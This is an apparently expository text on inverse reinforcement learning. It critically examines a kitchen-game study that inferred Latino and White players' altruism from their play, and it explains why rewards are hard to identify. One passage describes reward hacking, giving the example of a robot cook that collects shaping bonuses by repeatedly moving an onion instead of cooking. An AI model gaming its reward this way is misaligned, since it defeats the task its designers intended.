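Oliveira and colleagues trained a network with 18 inputs, one hidden layer of 200 units and about 4,000 weights. The inputs include the player's position, whether an onion is on the counter and whether the other cook is holding one. They do not include either player's score, although both scores were on the screen throughout the game. The learned reward therefore cannot depend directly on who is ahead, so it cannot directly represent the inequity aversion described earlier.

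For step 2 they used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which improves a policy by trial and error. The derivation requires the policy to be exactly as random as the trace model implies, but they describe theirs as maximising expected reward. This mismatch affects the size of the fitted reward. In the two-option case, a policy with no randomness would either always share or never share. The updates would lower the reward for sharing when the policy always shared and raise it when the policy never did, so $d$ would hover around 0 instead of settling at −1.65. PPO usually leaves some randomness in the policy, and the fitted difference depends on how much.

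### A demonstrator who always shares

Suppose every trace in the training set ends in sharing, either because a program produced them all or because the researcher sorted them that way. The observed rate of sharing is 1, but the predicted rate, $1/(1+e^{-d})$, is below 1 for every finite reward difference $d$. The gradient is therefore always positive and a larger $d$ always fits better, so no finite value is best. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives the general reason, which is that entropy regularisation forces the optimal policy to give every action some probability.

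The same problem arises in logistic regression when a straight boundary separates the two classes perfectly. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights then grow without limit, roughly as the logarithm of the number of training steps. With a step size of 1, the always-sharer's $d$ is about 4.6 after 100 steps, 6.9 after 1,000 and 9.2 after 10,000. The reported reward therefore doubles between 100 and 10,000 steps, while the predicted rate of sharing rises only from 99.0% to 99.99%.

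*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, concludes that only the direction of the weights is meaningful in such cases. In the two-option case, the direction indicates that sharing has a higher reward than cooking, which was obvious from the traces.

Researchers usually stop the growth with regularisation, a penalty on large weights. Huang and colleagues add one to prevent overfitting, and Oliveira and colleagues use a version called weight decay. The penalty keeps the fitted weights finite, but their size then depends on the penalty's strength. The table shows the two-option fit with a penalty of $\tfrac{c}{2}d^2$ subtracted from the average log-probability. The last column places the human traces on a scale from the never-sharer (0%) to the always-sharer (100%).

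| Penalty $c$ | $d$ if nobody shares | $d$ if 16.1% share | $d$ if everybody shares | Human traces on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.44 | −0.30 | 0.44 | 16% |
| 0.1 | −1.63 | −1.03 | 1.63 | 19% |
| 0.01 | −3.36 | −1.54 | 3.36 | 27% |
| 0.001 | −5.25 | −1.64 | 5.25 | 34% |
| 0 | no finite value | −1.65 | no finite value | undefined |

Depending on the penalty, the same 476 shares can put people a sixth or a third of the way up the scale. As the penalty shrinks towards zero, the extremes move ever further apart, and any group that sometimes shares and sometimes cooks moves towards the middle. Two groups with different rates of sharing keep their order, but the distance between them, as a fraction of the scale, changes with the penalty.

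This consequence of the model matters for the kitchen study because Oliveira and colleagues use agents trained on all-sharing and no-sharing traces as reference points. In their follow-up test about donating money, the reward for the other agent having the resource is 0 for the non-altruistic agent and 1 for the fully altruistic one, with the two human groups in between. The size of the reward behind the "fully altruistic" label depends on the training settings, so the label does not mark a fixed point.

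Those settings were a weight decay of 0.9 and a learning rate that starts at 0.001 and is repeatedly multiplied by 0.999. If this happens after every update, the learning rates never add up to more than 1, however long training continues. In the two-option model, that schedule alone would stop the always-sharer's $d$ at about 0.44. These figures can't be used to correct the study's results, because its weight decay acts on thousands of network weights, and a small change in each can change the reward a lot. Refitting all four agents with other penalties and training lengths would show how much the groups' positions depend on these choices.

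### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum-entropy IRL returns a single reward function. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, introduces it as a search for a distribution over reward functions, but the distribution in its derivation is over traces, and the output is one set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, does return a distribution over rewards:

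$$P(R \mid \text{traces}) \propto P(\text{traces} \mid R)\, P(R)$$

The researcher chooses a prior, $P(R)$, which is the probability of each reward function before any behaviour is observed. The likelihood, $P(\text{traces} \mid R)$, comes from the softmax rule with $Q^*$. Since the probability of each reward function given the traces can rarely be calculated exactly, a program takes a random walk through the reward functions, visiting each in proportion to that probability.

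With a fairly flat prior and the 2,958 onion traces, the two-option version gives a 95% probability that $d$ is between −1.75 and −1.55. That range is too narrow because the calculation treats the traces as independent, but only 300 people produced them and each person's choices tend to be similar.

The always-sharer shows the advantage of a distribution more clearly. A run of 476 shares out of 476 has a probability under 5% if $d$ is below about 5, so such values are hard to reconcile with the data. Values of 10 and 20 fit almost equally well, so the upper end of the distribution comes entirely from the prior. The distribution shows that the data give only a lower limit on $d$, which a single fitted number would hide.

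Methods that return a single reward function also rely on priors, though less explicitly. Wulfmeier and colleagues derive their weight decay from a prior that favours small weights. Rawat and Rust report that the heuristic Ng and Russell used to choose among reward functions similarly picks the most probable one under a prior that favours mostly zero rewards.

The main obstacle to Bayesian IRL is computation, because the program must solve for a new policy for each reward function it considers. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in fairly simple environments, such as small grids. Zhou and colleagues could use a Bayesian method in live traffic prediction because they estimated only one angle per driver rather than a whole reward function.

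## A kitchen game played by two groups of people

Oliveira and colleagues used the onion game to test whether a program could learn how altruistic a cultural group is by watching its members play. They modelled the idea on child development. Andrew Meltzoff, a psychologist on the team, said in a University of Washington press release that children's values are "more 'caught' than 'taught'". The team measured how much people in two groups helped, fitted reward functions to the recorded play, and then gave simulated agents with those rewards a chance to donate money.

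### Three rounds with a hidden program

The game is a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a commercial video game in which players cook meals against the clock. Each cook works in a separate half of the kitchen, and only a shared counter connects the halves. To make a soup, a cook puts three onions in a pot, fetches a bowl, fills it and carries it to a delivery point. Each delivery earns 10 points, and the cooks score separately. The onion store is close to the stove on the left side and far from it on the right.

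Everyone played three rounds of 60 seconds. In Rounds 1 and 3, the player had the left side, and the cook on the right called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed, shown by an exclamation mark at the counter. In Round 2, the player moved to the bad side, with a partner who either shared onions or never did. A computer program controlled the other cook in every round, but as far as the players could tell, they were helping or ignoring a person.

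Before Round 1, players had to pass three training steps by moving around the kitchen, taking ingredients to the stove and delivering a soup. Oliveira and colleagues don't list passing an onion among the basic actions. Over the three rounds, every player delivered a soup or gave help at least once, 90% did so at least four times, and half did so more than ten times. Nearly everyone could evidently play the game, but these figures count soups and help together, so they don't show how many players understood what the counter was for.

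### Who played, and for what

The players were 300 US adults, recruited online between November 2021 and September 2022. Of these, 190 identified as White and 110 as Latino, a term the researchers use for anyone who was born in Latin America or has ancestors from there. About two-thirds came through the recruitment site Prolific and the rest through two others, Positly and MTurk. Oliveira and colleagues don't report how many people in each group came from each site.

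Each Prolific player received \$2 for about 10 minutes, and nobody's pay depended on how many soups they delivered. A player who gave away an onion therefore lost points but no money. This was still generous, but it is weak evidence of what people would do if generosity cost them money. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that the lack of a financial stake may have accentuated the difference between the groups, and they suggest repeating the game with a payment for each soup.

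The researchers predicted that Latino players would share more. Earlier work describes Latino Americans as more collectivist, meaning they give more priority to group harmony and other people's welfare, and White Americans as more individualistic. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Joseph, 2025) also traces the project to research by Meltzoff and fellow team member Rodolfo Cortes Barragan on altruism in children as young as 19 months. They found unusually high levels of sharing among children raised in Latino American culture. The general link between collectivism and kindness is disputed, for instance in *Westerners are warm fuzzy collectivists, not competitive egoists* (Rutar, 2026), though that paper relies on surveys comparing China with the United States.

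### How much the groups shared

In Round 1, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered (standard deviation 0.28), and White players shared 0.14 (standard deviation 0.21). An analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would produce, gave F = 11.81 and P < 0.001.

The difference is unlikely to be a fluke, but it is modest, at about 0.4 standard deviations. Group membership accounts for about 4% of the variation in sharing between players, so someone's group is a poor guide to how they played. In both groups the standard deviation is larger than the average. Since sharing can't fall below zero, this suggests that most people shared little and a few shared a lot. San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) stresses that the research is not meant to categorise individuals or reinforce stereotypes, and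 the small difference between the groups is a good reason not to use it that way.

Onions per soup is also an awkward measure, because a player who gives away every onion delivers no soup and has no ratio. Such players may matter a good deal. The Round 1 traces record 476 onions going to the counter and 2,482 going into players' own pots. At three onions a soup, the players can't have delivered more than 827 soups, so together they gave away at least 0.58 onions per soup, while the two group averages combine to only 0.18.

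An average of individual ratios can differ from the ratio of the totals, but a gap this large in this direction would require the people who delivered the most soups to also share the most, which is unlikely when sharing takes time. A more plausible explanation is that the averages leave out players who delivered no soup, or count them as zero. Oliveira and colleagues don't explain how they treated these players, although someone could check using their published data and code. If this explanation is right, the reported averages miss some of the most generous players, while the training traces include every onion those players passed. The researchers also don't report what share of each group's traces ended at the counter, which the fitted rewards have to reproduce.

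### Men, women and politics

The two groups differed in gender balance as well as ethnicity. Women made up 51.8% of the Latino players and 77.9% of the White players. This matters because men shared "about 10% more" than women in Round 1, a difference that Oliveira and colleagues describe in an appendix as double that between the cultural groups.

It is unclear what the 10% is a percentage of. If men shared 0.10 more onions per soup than women, the imbalance would produce a gap of about 0.026 between the groups, about a quarter of the 0.10 the researchers found. If "double" refers to that 0.10, men shared 0.20 more, and the imbalance would account for about half of the gap. Oliveira and colleagues answer that Latino players still shared significantly more in an analysis that controlled for age, gender and political orientation. That is a good reply about the behaviour, but they describe no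 such adjustment to the training traces. Men were about half of the players behind the "Latino" reward function and under a quarter of those behind the "White" one, so some of the difference between the two functions may be a difference between men and women.

The two groups also differed in their political views. Among Latino players, 54.6% placed themselves on the left, 20.9% in the centre and 24.5% on the right. The figures for White players were 42.6%, 41.1% and 16.3%. The appendix reports that, among players whose partner had helped them in Round 2, those on the left shared more in Round 3 than those in the centre. This pattern didn't appear among players whose partner hadn't helped. Oliveira and colleagues calculate that they would need 205 people in each political group to test this properly, and they had 141, 101 and 58.

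### Sharing after being helped

The Round 2 experiment is stronger evidence of cause and effect than the comparison of groups because it assigned players at random, which is impossible with cultural background. Players who had received onions shared significantly more in Round 3 than in Round 1 (F = 26.89, P < 0.0001), an increase the researchers describe as "two times more shared onions per soup delivered". Players with the selfish partner shared about as much as before (F = 0.61, P = 0.44). Oliveira and colleagues should also have compared the two changes directly, but the gap is wide enough that such a test would probably find a difference.

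Players may have shared more to return a favour, or because sharing now looked like the custom of the game. They may also have learned what the counter was for by taking onions from it. Oliveira and colleagues compare the effect to the way people adjust their behaviour to match others'. Whichever explanation is right, one minute with a generous partner changed how much people shared, so a player's Round 1 rate is not a fixed trait.

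The difference between Latino and White players was statistically significant only in Round 1. Latino players still tended to share more afterwards, but by then both groups had spent a minute at the bad end of the kitchen and half of each group had met a helpful partner. The researchers used only Round 1 for training, which keeps the data free of the experiment's effects, but the resulting reward functions describe people when they had the least experience of the game.

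### Four sets of traces

Oliveira and colleagues assumed that the groups would differ most in what players did after picking up an onion, so the traces run only from the pick-up to the drop. They also deleted every moment in which the player stood still. This makes the traces simpler to fit, but it also removes any pauses when a player was deciding what to do or watching the neighbour.

Each of the 2,958 traces went into two of the four training sets, one chosen by where the onion ended up and the other by the player's group. A player who passed one onion in ten contributed one trace to the altruistic set and nine to the non-altruistic set. The altruistic set therefore contains altruistic acts, whoever performed them, and many of the same people probably appear in both sets. Meltzoff, however, told Joseph that the results suggest AI can learn altruistic behaviour "if given data from altruistic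 humans to begin with".

People who carried more onions have more weight in the Latino and White sets, so a fast player affects the reward attributed to the group more than a slow player does.

### Eighteen numbers for each moment

For each moment in a trace, the network that computes the reward receives 18 numbers:

| Input | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Player's position relative to the onion store | 2 |
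| Player's position relative to the shared counter | 2 |
| Player's position relative to the stove | 2 |
| Direction the player is facing | 4 |
| Place on the shortest path from the onion store to the stove, with an onion in hand | 4 |
| Whether an onion is on the counter | 1 |
| Whether there are onions in the player's pot | 1 |
| Whether the player is holding an onion | 1 |
| Whether the other cook is holding an onion | 1 |

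The researchers chose these inputs by judgement and adjusted them after seeing training results. The inputs slightly favour cooking, because four of them measure progress towards the stove and none measures progress towards the counter, although the network can infer the distance to the counter from the player's position. No input records soup deliveries, the only thing that earned points in the game. The traces end before any soup is ready, so the reward for cooking has to come from the earlier steps.

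Oliveira and colleagues list the hand-picked inputs among the study's limitations. They would like future agents to learn their own features that apply to many tasks, but they note that people may find learned features harder to interpret.

### The Sharing Ratio and the learned values

With the maximum-entropy method, the researchers trained one reward function on each set of traces. To compare the four functions they calculated a Sharing Ratio, which starts from the average reward along a trace:

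$$\text{ART}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{norm}(r_t), \qquad \text{Sharing Ratio} = \frac{\text{ART}(\text{sharing trace})}{\text{ART}(\text{cooking trace})}$$

Here $r_t$ is the learned reward at step $t$, $n$ is the number of steps in the trace, and "norm" rescales rewards so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Suppose the rescaled rewards are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 along a three-step sharing trace, and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 along a cooking trace. The averages are 0.5 and 0.7, so the ratio is 0.71. Oliveira and colleagues interpret a higher ratio as a sign that the group finds sharing an onion more rewarding relative to cooking with it.

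The fully altruistic agent had the highest ratio and the non-altruistic agent the lowest. The Latino agent's ratio was higher than the White agent's and closer to the fully altruistic agent's. Even the non-altruistic agent's ratio was above zero, which Oliveira and colleagues attribute to the similarity between sharing and cooking traces. Both begin at the onion store with an onion in hand, so a reward function that favours these features gives some reward to any trace.

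The order of the four agents matches the order in which people shared, as it should if the training worked. The rewards came from the same traces that showed the difference in sharing, so this match is more a check on the fit than separate evidence about the players. The gaps between the ratios depend on the rescaling and training settings as well as on the players' behaviour.

The researchers also estimated how much individual inputs contribute to the reward. Onions in the player's own pot, the stated aim of the game, have a high value in both groups' functions. An onion on the counter and the other cook holding an onion are both worth more in the Latino function than in the White one. If onions in the pot are worth 1, the other cook's onion is worth 0.27 in the Latino function and 0.08 in the White one.

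Oliveira and colleagues see this as an advantage over large neural networks, because a developer could inspect such values and notice when a system has learned something undesirable. But their reward function is also a neural network, so the value of one input can depend on all the others. An onion in the pot might add a lot to the reward when the player is near the stove and little when at the counter. The researchers don't explain how they reduced the network to one number per input, or how they put those numbers on a common scale.

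The figures for the other cook's onion are especially hard to interpret. A trace ends when the player puts an onion down, before the neighbour can pick it up, so any onion the neighbour holds during a trace is one it fetched itself or one the player passed earlier. The Latino function may give this input a higher value because the players wanted the neighbour to have onions, or only because frequent passing left the neighbour holding them more often, and the traces would look much the same either way.

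### Six new kitchens

Oliveira and colleagues made six new kitchens by moving the onion store, the counters and the player's starting position, to test whether the learned rewards still apply in a different layout. Passing an onion takes fewer steps than cooking with it in three of the kitchens, more in two, and about the same number in one. The researchers used the reward functions from the original kitchen without further training.

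The Latino agent had a higher Sharing Ratio than the White agent in all six kitchens. Both agents had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three where passing is the shorter trip. The reward functions therefore produce sensible results when the distances change. Oliveira and colleagues acknowledge that an agent trained by direct imitation would also reproduce each group's average behaviour in the original game. They see the ability to carry over to new kitchens as the main advantage of inverse reinforcement learning, but they did not run an imitating agent in those kitchens, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

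The six results point in the same direction, but they are not independent evidence because each compares the same two reward functions. If one function gives more reward to an onion on the counter, it will probably assign a higher value to sharing wherever the counter is. Nobody played the new layouts, so the test also doesn't show how people might respond to the extra walking. A group that shares more when passing is quick may not share more when it is slow, and finding out would require new players.

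### From onions to money

The researchers then turned to an invented money problem called Keep or Donate. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent with 2. At every step, each agent pays an expense of either 1 unit (probability 0.8) or 2 units (probability 0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the first agent receives a salary of 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer agent receives 2. The interval and the first agent's salary are random. At each of 100 steps, the first agent either keeps its money or donates 1 unit.

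Under these rules, the first agent earns about 1.25 units per step on average and spends 1.2, so it has little to give away. The poorer agent earns about 0.25 and also has to spend 1.2. Over 100 steps, the first agent has roughly 10 units to spare, counting its starting balance, while the poorer agent is short by more than 90. The first agent therefore can't keep both of them solvent for long, however much it gives.

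To use the kitchen rewards here, Oliveira and colleagues treated both onions and money as examples of a resource. "Other agent has onion" became "other agent has the resource", and "onions in pot" became "I have the resource". They made this mapping by hand and warn that hand-made features can introduce bias.

Other mappings would have been just as reasonable. The kitchen inputs include whether the player is holding an onion, which looks like a closer match for having money than onions already in a pot. But the player holds an onion throughout every trace, so the traces contain almost no information about the value of holding one. An onion on the counter is the clearest sign of giving in the game, but it has no counterpart in the money problem.

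Each agent earns its "I have the resource" reward whenever its own balance is above zero, and its "other agent has the resource" reward whenever the poorer agent's balance is above zero. Oliveira and colleagues added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. The last column of this table is a rough calculation of when a donation is worthwhile.

| Agent | "Other agent has the resource" | "I have the resource" | Donates if the chance of later missing the unit is below |
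|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | 1 | never gains by donating |
| White | 0.08 | 1 | 4% |
| Latino | 0.27 | 1 | 13.5% |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The calculation assumes that one unit keeps either agent above zero for about one more step, and it ignores discounting. Keeping the poorer agent above zero for an extra step is worth 0.27 to the Latino agent. If the Latino agent later runs out one step sooner because it donated, its reward for that step falls from 1 to −1, a loss of 2. Donating therefore increases its expected reward when the chance of that loss is below 0.27/2, or 0.135.

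The agents learned their policies through Q-learning, a trial-and-error method, over 100,000 practice episodes. In 100 test episodes the Latino agent donated more often than the White agent. The agents tended to give when their own balance was high and the poorer agent had little or nothing left. This fits the calculation, since a richer donor is less likely to need the unit it gives away. The Latino agent also donated more in episodes of 200 steps, and when the researchers changed the probability of the smaller expense to 0.9 or 0.7.

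The Latino and White agents have the same rules, penalty and reward for having their own money. They differ in only one number, and the agent with the larger number has more reason to give, so the simulation could hardly have turned out differently. Because the varied settings all keep that number, they show that the result doesn't depend on the details of the expenses, but they don't test the mapping.

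The mapping also means that the agent gives up little by being generous. "I have the resource" is worth 1 whether the agent has 1 unit or 30, because the kitchen inputs record whether there are onions in the pot but not how many. The only drawback of giving away a surplus unit is therefore a higher risk of running out. Most people, however, would prefer 30 units of money to 1. If the reward had counted every unit, each donation would have reduced the agent's reward by 1 and added only 0.27 or 0.08, so neither group's agent would have donated anything. In the original game, by contrast, passing an onion always took time from the player's own cooking.

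The University of Washington describes the agents as applying a learned value to a new scenario, but the researchers did part of that step themselves by deciding what the onions stood for. The test does show that a number learned in one setting can produce sensible-looking decisions in another once somebody has connected the two. Oliveira and colleagues are fairly open about this in the article, where they say the result depends on features that either the agent or a human designer can generalise.

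### What people would do with the money

No Latino or White participants played Keep or Donate, so the agents' donations can't be compared with people's. Oliveira and colleagues suggest running the game with both groups. They state in advance that if the groups' donations don't match the agents' behaviour, they would conclude that the AI is culturally misaligned, possibly because one narrow task can't capture a culture's values. This would be the most informative follow-up to the study, because the results could count against the reward functions.

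The researchers cite an experiment by the anthropologist Lee Cronk in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing can change how the same people behave in the same game, switching from onions to money could too.

The kitchen game covers only one kind of helping, with one obvious way to do it and little at stake. Oliveira and colleagues call the work a proof of concept, noting that they studied only two groups and that real decisions about altruism often have no clearly right answer. Rajesh Rao, the senior author, told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with larger and more varied data from each culture, and that a company could use it to tune a model to a culture before releasing it there. More varied data would help with the narrowness of the game. Collecting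 more onion traces of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of how often each group passes onions, but it would not correct the balance of men and women or replace the mapping that the researchers made by hand.

A system that learns from a community's behaviour could also learn its prejudices. Oliveira and colleagues raise this risk and propose filtering both what the system observes and what it does. Somebody would then have to decide which of a group's habits the system should learn, and the observed behaviour isn't enough to decide that.

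## Why one pattern of behaviour fits many rewards

A learned number, such as the 0.27 or 0.08 that separated the Latino and White agents, is informative about a group only if other numbers would have fitted the players' behaviour less well. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited data would single it out. Otherwise, the data leave a set of functions that all predict the same behaviour, and more data of the same kind can't shrink that set. To narrow it, a researcher has to add assumptions or observe people in new circumstances.

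### Zeros, constants and units

If we assume that an agent never errs, a reward of zero everywhere fits anything it does. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, point out another simple reward function that fits, which gives the observed action in each state any positive reward and every other action zero. For a cook who always keeps onions, the researcher could therefore assign any positive reward to keeping them.

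The softmax rule excludes the zero reward unless the person chooses at random, and it lets an observer learn from mistakes. Suppose a cook keeps 83% of onions, passes 16% and throws 1% on the floor. With a choice precision of 1, passing must be worth about 2.8 more than throwing. If the cook never erred, they would keep every onion, and an observer could not tell which of the other two actions they preferred. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that softmax behaviour reveals how a reward function ranks all policies in the environment where the agent acts, while perfectly optimal behaviour usually reveals only which policies are best.

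Adding the same constant to the reward at every step does not change choices if all traces have the same length. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on travel decisions, warns that the constant matters when lengths vary. The onion traces vary in length. Suppose passing takes three steps and cooking takes five. An extra 0.5 per step adds 1.5 to a sharing trace and 2.5 to a cooking trace, so the log odds of sharing fall from −1.65 to −2.65 and the predicted rate of sharing falls from 16.1% to 6.6%.

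The units of reward are arbitrary too, because doubling every reward and halving $\beta$ leaves every probability unchanged. But the scale matters when a researcher combines the learned reward with something in other units, as Oliveira and colleagues did when they added a penalty of 1 for running out of money. If they had doubled the Latino agent's two learned values and kept the penalty at 1, the agent would donate when its chance of later missing the donated unit was below 18%, instead of 13.5%. Their convention of setting the value of one's own resource to 1 therefore affects how generous the agent is.

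### Four cooks who pass equally often

The trade between reward and precision causes more trouble when the researcher wants to estimate an altruism weight. Suppose that helping costs the helper $c$ points and gives the other person $b$ points. Helping is then worth $\lambda b - c$ more than not helping, and the softmax rule gives

$$\log\frac{P(\text{help})}{P(\text{not help})} = \beta(\lambda b - c).$$

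The onion traces have log odds of −1.65. If $b = c = 1$, any $\lambda$ and $\beta$ with $\beta(1-\lambda) = 1.65$ reproduce them. Four cooks with such values are listed below, along with what each would do if helping gave the neighbour 3 points instead of 1.

| Cook | $\lambda$ | $\beta$ | Helps when $b = 1$ | Helps when $b = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiteful | −1 | 0.825 | 16.1% | 3.6% |
| Self-interested | 0 | 1.65 | 16.1% | 16.1% |
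| Moderately altruistic | 0.5 | 3.3 | 16.1% | 83.9% |
| Strongly altruistic | 0.9 | 16.5 | 16.1% | almost always |

The self-interested cook passes onions only by mistake. The spiteful cook dislikes passing them twice as much as the self-interested cook does, but is more prone to mistakes. The strongly altruistic cook values the neighbour's points almost as much as their own. This cook finds passing an onion only 0.1 points worse than keeping it, but is precise enough to act on that difference.

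Observing a million more onions with the same trade-off would not distinguish the four. The data exclude only weights of 1 or more, because a cook with such a weight would help at least half the time. A researcher can get a single answer by fixing $\beta$ in advance, but that choice determines even the sign of $\lambda$. Fixing $\beta$ at 1 gives $\lambda = -0.65$, which looks like spite, and fixing it at 5 gives $\lambda = 0.67$, which looks like substantial concern.

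### Changing the price of helping

One remedy, suggested by the last column of the table, is to observe the same people at a different combination of $b$ and $c$. If half of them help when $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, the log odds are zero, so $3\lambda - 1 = 0$ and $\lambda = 1/3$. Putting this weight into the first equation gives $\beta = 1.65/(2/3)$, or about 2.5. None of the four cooks in the table fits both observations.

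Economists have used this method in the laboratory. In *Giving According to GARP*, Andreoni and Miller (2002) varied the price of giving, meaning how much money people had to give up for each unit the other person received.

The price at which people help half the time is especially useful because the log odds there are zero for any positive $\beta$, so the researcher can calculate $\lambda = c/b$ without knowing how carefully people choose. This reasoning applies to one person or to a group of similar people. A group in which half always help and half never do would also help half the time, but nobody in it would have a weight of 1/3.

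Raising $b$ and $c$ in proportion does not distinguish the four cooks in the table. If both rise from 1 to 2, all four have log odds of −3.3 and help 3.6% of the time. The ratio of $b$ to $c$ has to change by a reasonable amount. Suppose a researcher holds $c$ fixed and has 2,958 independent choices at each of two values of $b$. If the values are 1 and 3, the standard error of the product $\beta\lambda$, whose true value is 0.825, is about 0.03. If they are 1 and 1.1, it is about 0.7, so the data would be compatible with no concern for others.

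Two costs are enough only because the formula has two unknowns. If the cook also gets a bonus $g$ from the act of giving, the log odds become $\beta(g + \lambda b - c)$. Whenever helping costs 1 point, a cook with no bonus, $\lambda = 1/3$ and $\beta = 2.475$ behaves like one with a bonus of 0.5, $\lambda = 1/6$ and $\beta = 4.95$. Changing $b$ alone can't distinguish them, because both respond to it in the same way. Raising the cost to 2 while keeping $b = 3$ can, because the first cook would then help 7.8% of the time and the second 0.7%.

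In the kitchen game, passing items to a neighbour mostly takes up a player's time, and moving the onion store or the counter changes how much. Recording the same people in several of the study's six new layouts would supply the missing variation in that time, and would probably reveal more about their concern for the neighbour than many more rounds in the original kitchen.

### Rewards that cancel along a path

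Changing the price separates concern from precision when the researcher already knows what counts as a cost and a benefit. IRL usually has to learn that too, and problems with many steps add another kind of ambiguity. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) studied this ambiguity because engineers often add rewards for intermediate progress to help a program learn, and the program sometimes learns to collect those rewards instead of doing the task. For example, a robot cook that gets a bonus for each onion placed on the counter might repeatedly put down and pick up the same onion instead of cooking.

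Potential-based shaping avoids this. The engineer chooses a potential $\Phi$, which is any function that gives a number to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward for every step:

$$R'(s, a, s') = R(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.95 and the potential is 2 when an onion is on the counter and 0 otherwise. The cook gets $0.95 \times 2 = 1.9$ extra points for placing an onion. If the onion lies there for one step, the cook loses 0.1, then loses 2 when the neighbour takes it. After discounting, these amounts are 1.9, −0.095 and −1.805, which add up to zero.

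The same cancellation happens along any path. The first step adds $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ and the second, after discounting, subtracts it again, and so on for every state in the middle. Over $T$ steps, only the two ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the path gets longer, $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches $-\Phi(s_0)$. The return of every path from the same starting state therefore changes by the same amount. Shaping lowers $Q^*(s,a)$ by $\Phi(s)$ for every action in a state, so the differences between actions and the softmax probabilities stay the same.

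Ng and colleagues proved that shaping always preserves the best policy. They also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, the only other change guaranteed to preserve it is multiplying all rewards by a positive number.

This makes altruism hard to measure. A cook whose reward function gives 1.9 points for placing an onion on the counter would behave identically to a cook with no interest in the neighbour, as long as the function also has matching losses later. The reward for one helpful act is therefore little evidence of generosity unless the researcher also looks at the rewards for everything that follows.

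The onion traces end when the player drops the onion, before any consequences follow. A trace that ends with the onion on the counter finishes in a state with potential 2, while one that ends at the pot finishes in a state with potential 0, so the extra rewards no longer cancel. Because the fit treats the drop as the end, it counts whatever the player expected to happen next, such as a later soup or an end to the neighbour's calls, as reward within the trace. The learned value of passing therefore combines the value of the act itself with the value of its expected consequences.

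### What a complete policy leaves open

Cao and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity remains when an observer knows the whole policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the choice precision. They assume an agent who chooses as in maximum causal entropy, and write the reward as a function of the state and action. For any function $v$ that gives a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its long-run value:

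$$R(s,a) = \tfrac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

The observer can choose $v$ freely. Suppose a cook passes 16.1% of onions. With $v = 0$ everywhere and $\beta = 1$, the reward is −1.83 for passing and −0.18 for keeping, so the cook seems to dislike passing itself. With another $v$, the cook enjoys passing but expects less reward afterwards. Both reward functions give the same policy because behaviour depends on the sum of immediate and future rewards.

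In a kitchen with 1,000 states and six actions, the reward function has 6,000 values. The policy supplies only 5,000 independent numbers, five per state, because the six probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves 1,000 reward values undetermined, one per state. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this kind of result from finite sets of states and actions to continuous ones, where the data also don't determine the reward for actions the agent never takes.

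Economists who infer preferences from sequences of choices have the same problem. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) presents a solution that Magnac and Thesmar published in 2002. The researcher assumes that the reward for one action, called the anchor, is known in every state, and this supplies the missing numbers. In the kitchen, the anchor might be standing still, with a reward of zero everywhere. If players find it unpleasant to stand still while the neighbour calls for help, that assumption is wrong and will make the estimated reward for passing wrong too.

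A researcher can also assume that the reward depends only on the state, as in the kitchen study. Cao and colleagues show that one environment can then be enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if people's actions affect the next state in sufficiently varied ways. One environment is not enough if, for example, a cook moves exactly one square on a chessboard at every step, so that the colour under their feet always alternates. Adding 1 to the reward of every black square and subtracting $1/\gamma$ from every white one then changes the total by an amount that depends only on the starting square, so the cook's behaviour stays the same.

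Skalse and Abate also let the reward depend on the next state, which reveals a further ambiguity. Suppose the neighbour uses half of the onions they receive and ignores the rest. A kind cook gets 2 points for each passed onion the neighbour uses, a malicious cook gets 2 points for each one the neighbour ignores, and neither gets points otherwise. Passing an onion is worth 1 point on average to each cook, so they pass equally often. Skalse and Abate call a change in reward that preserves this average S′-redistribution, where S′ is the next state. They prove that two reward functions produce the same softmax policy exactly when they differ by shaping, by redistribution or by both, and that the same is true for maximum causal entropy.

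### Observing a second environment

Observing behaviour in a second environment narrows the set of possible rewards. Each environment has its own set of reward functions that fit the observed policy, and a true reward that applies in both environments must belong to both sets. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments fix the reward up to a constant if their transition probabilities or discount factors differ in the right way. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that the method fails when shaping the true reward with a different potential in each environment can produce the same wrong function in both.

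Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that a computer can check. Let $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ be the tables of transition probabilities for action $a$ in the two environments, with one row and one column for each of $n$ states. The researcher stacks these tables for all $k$ actions and checks whether

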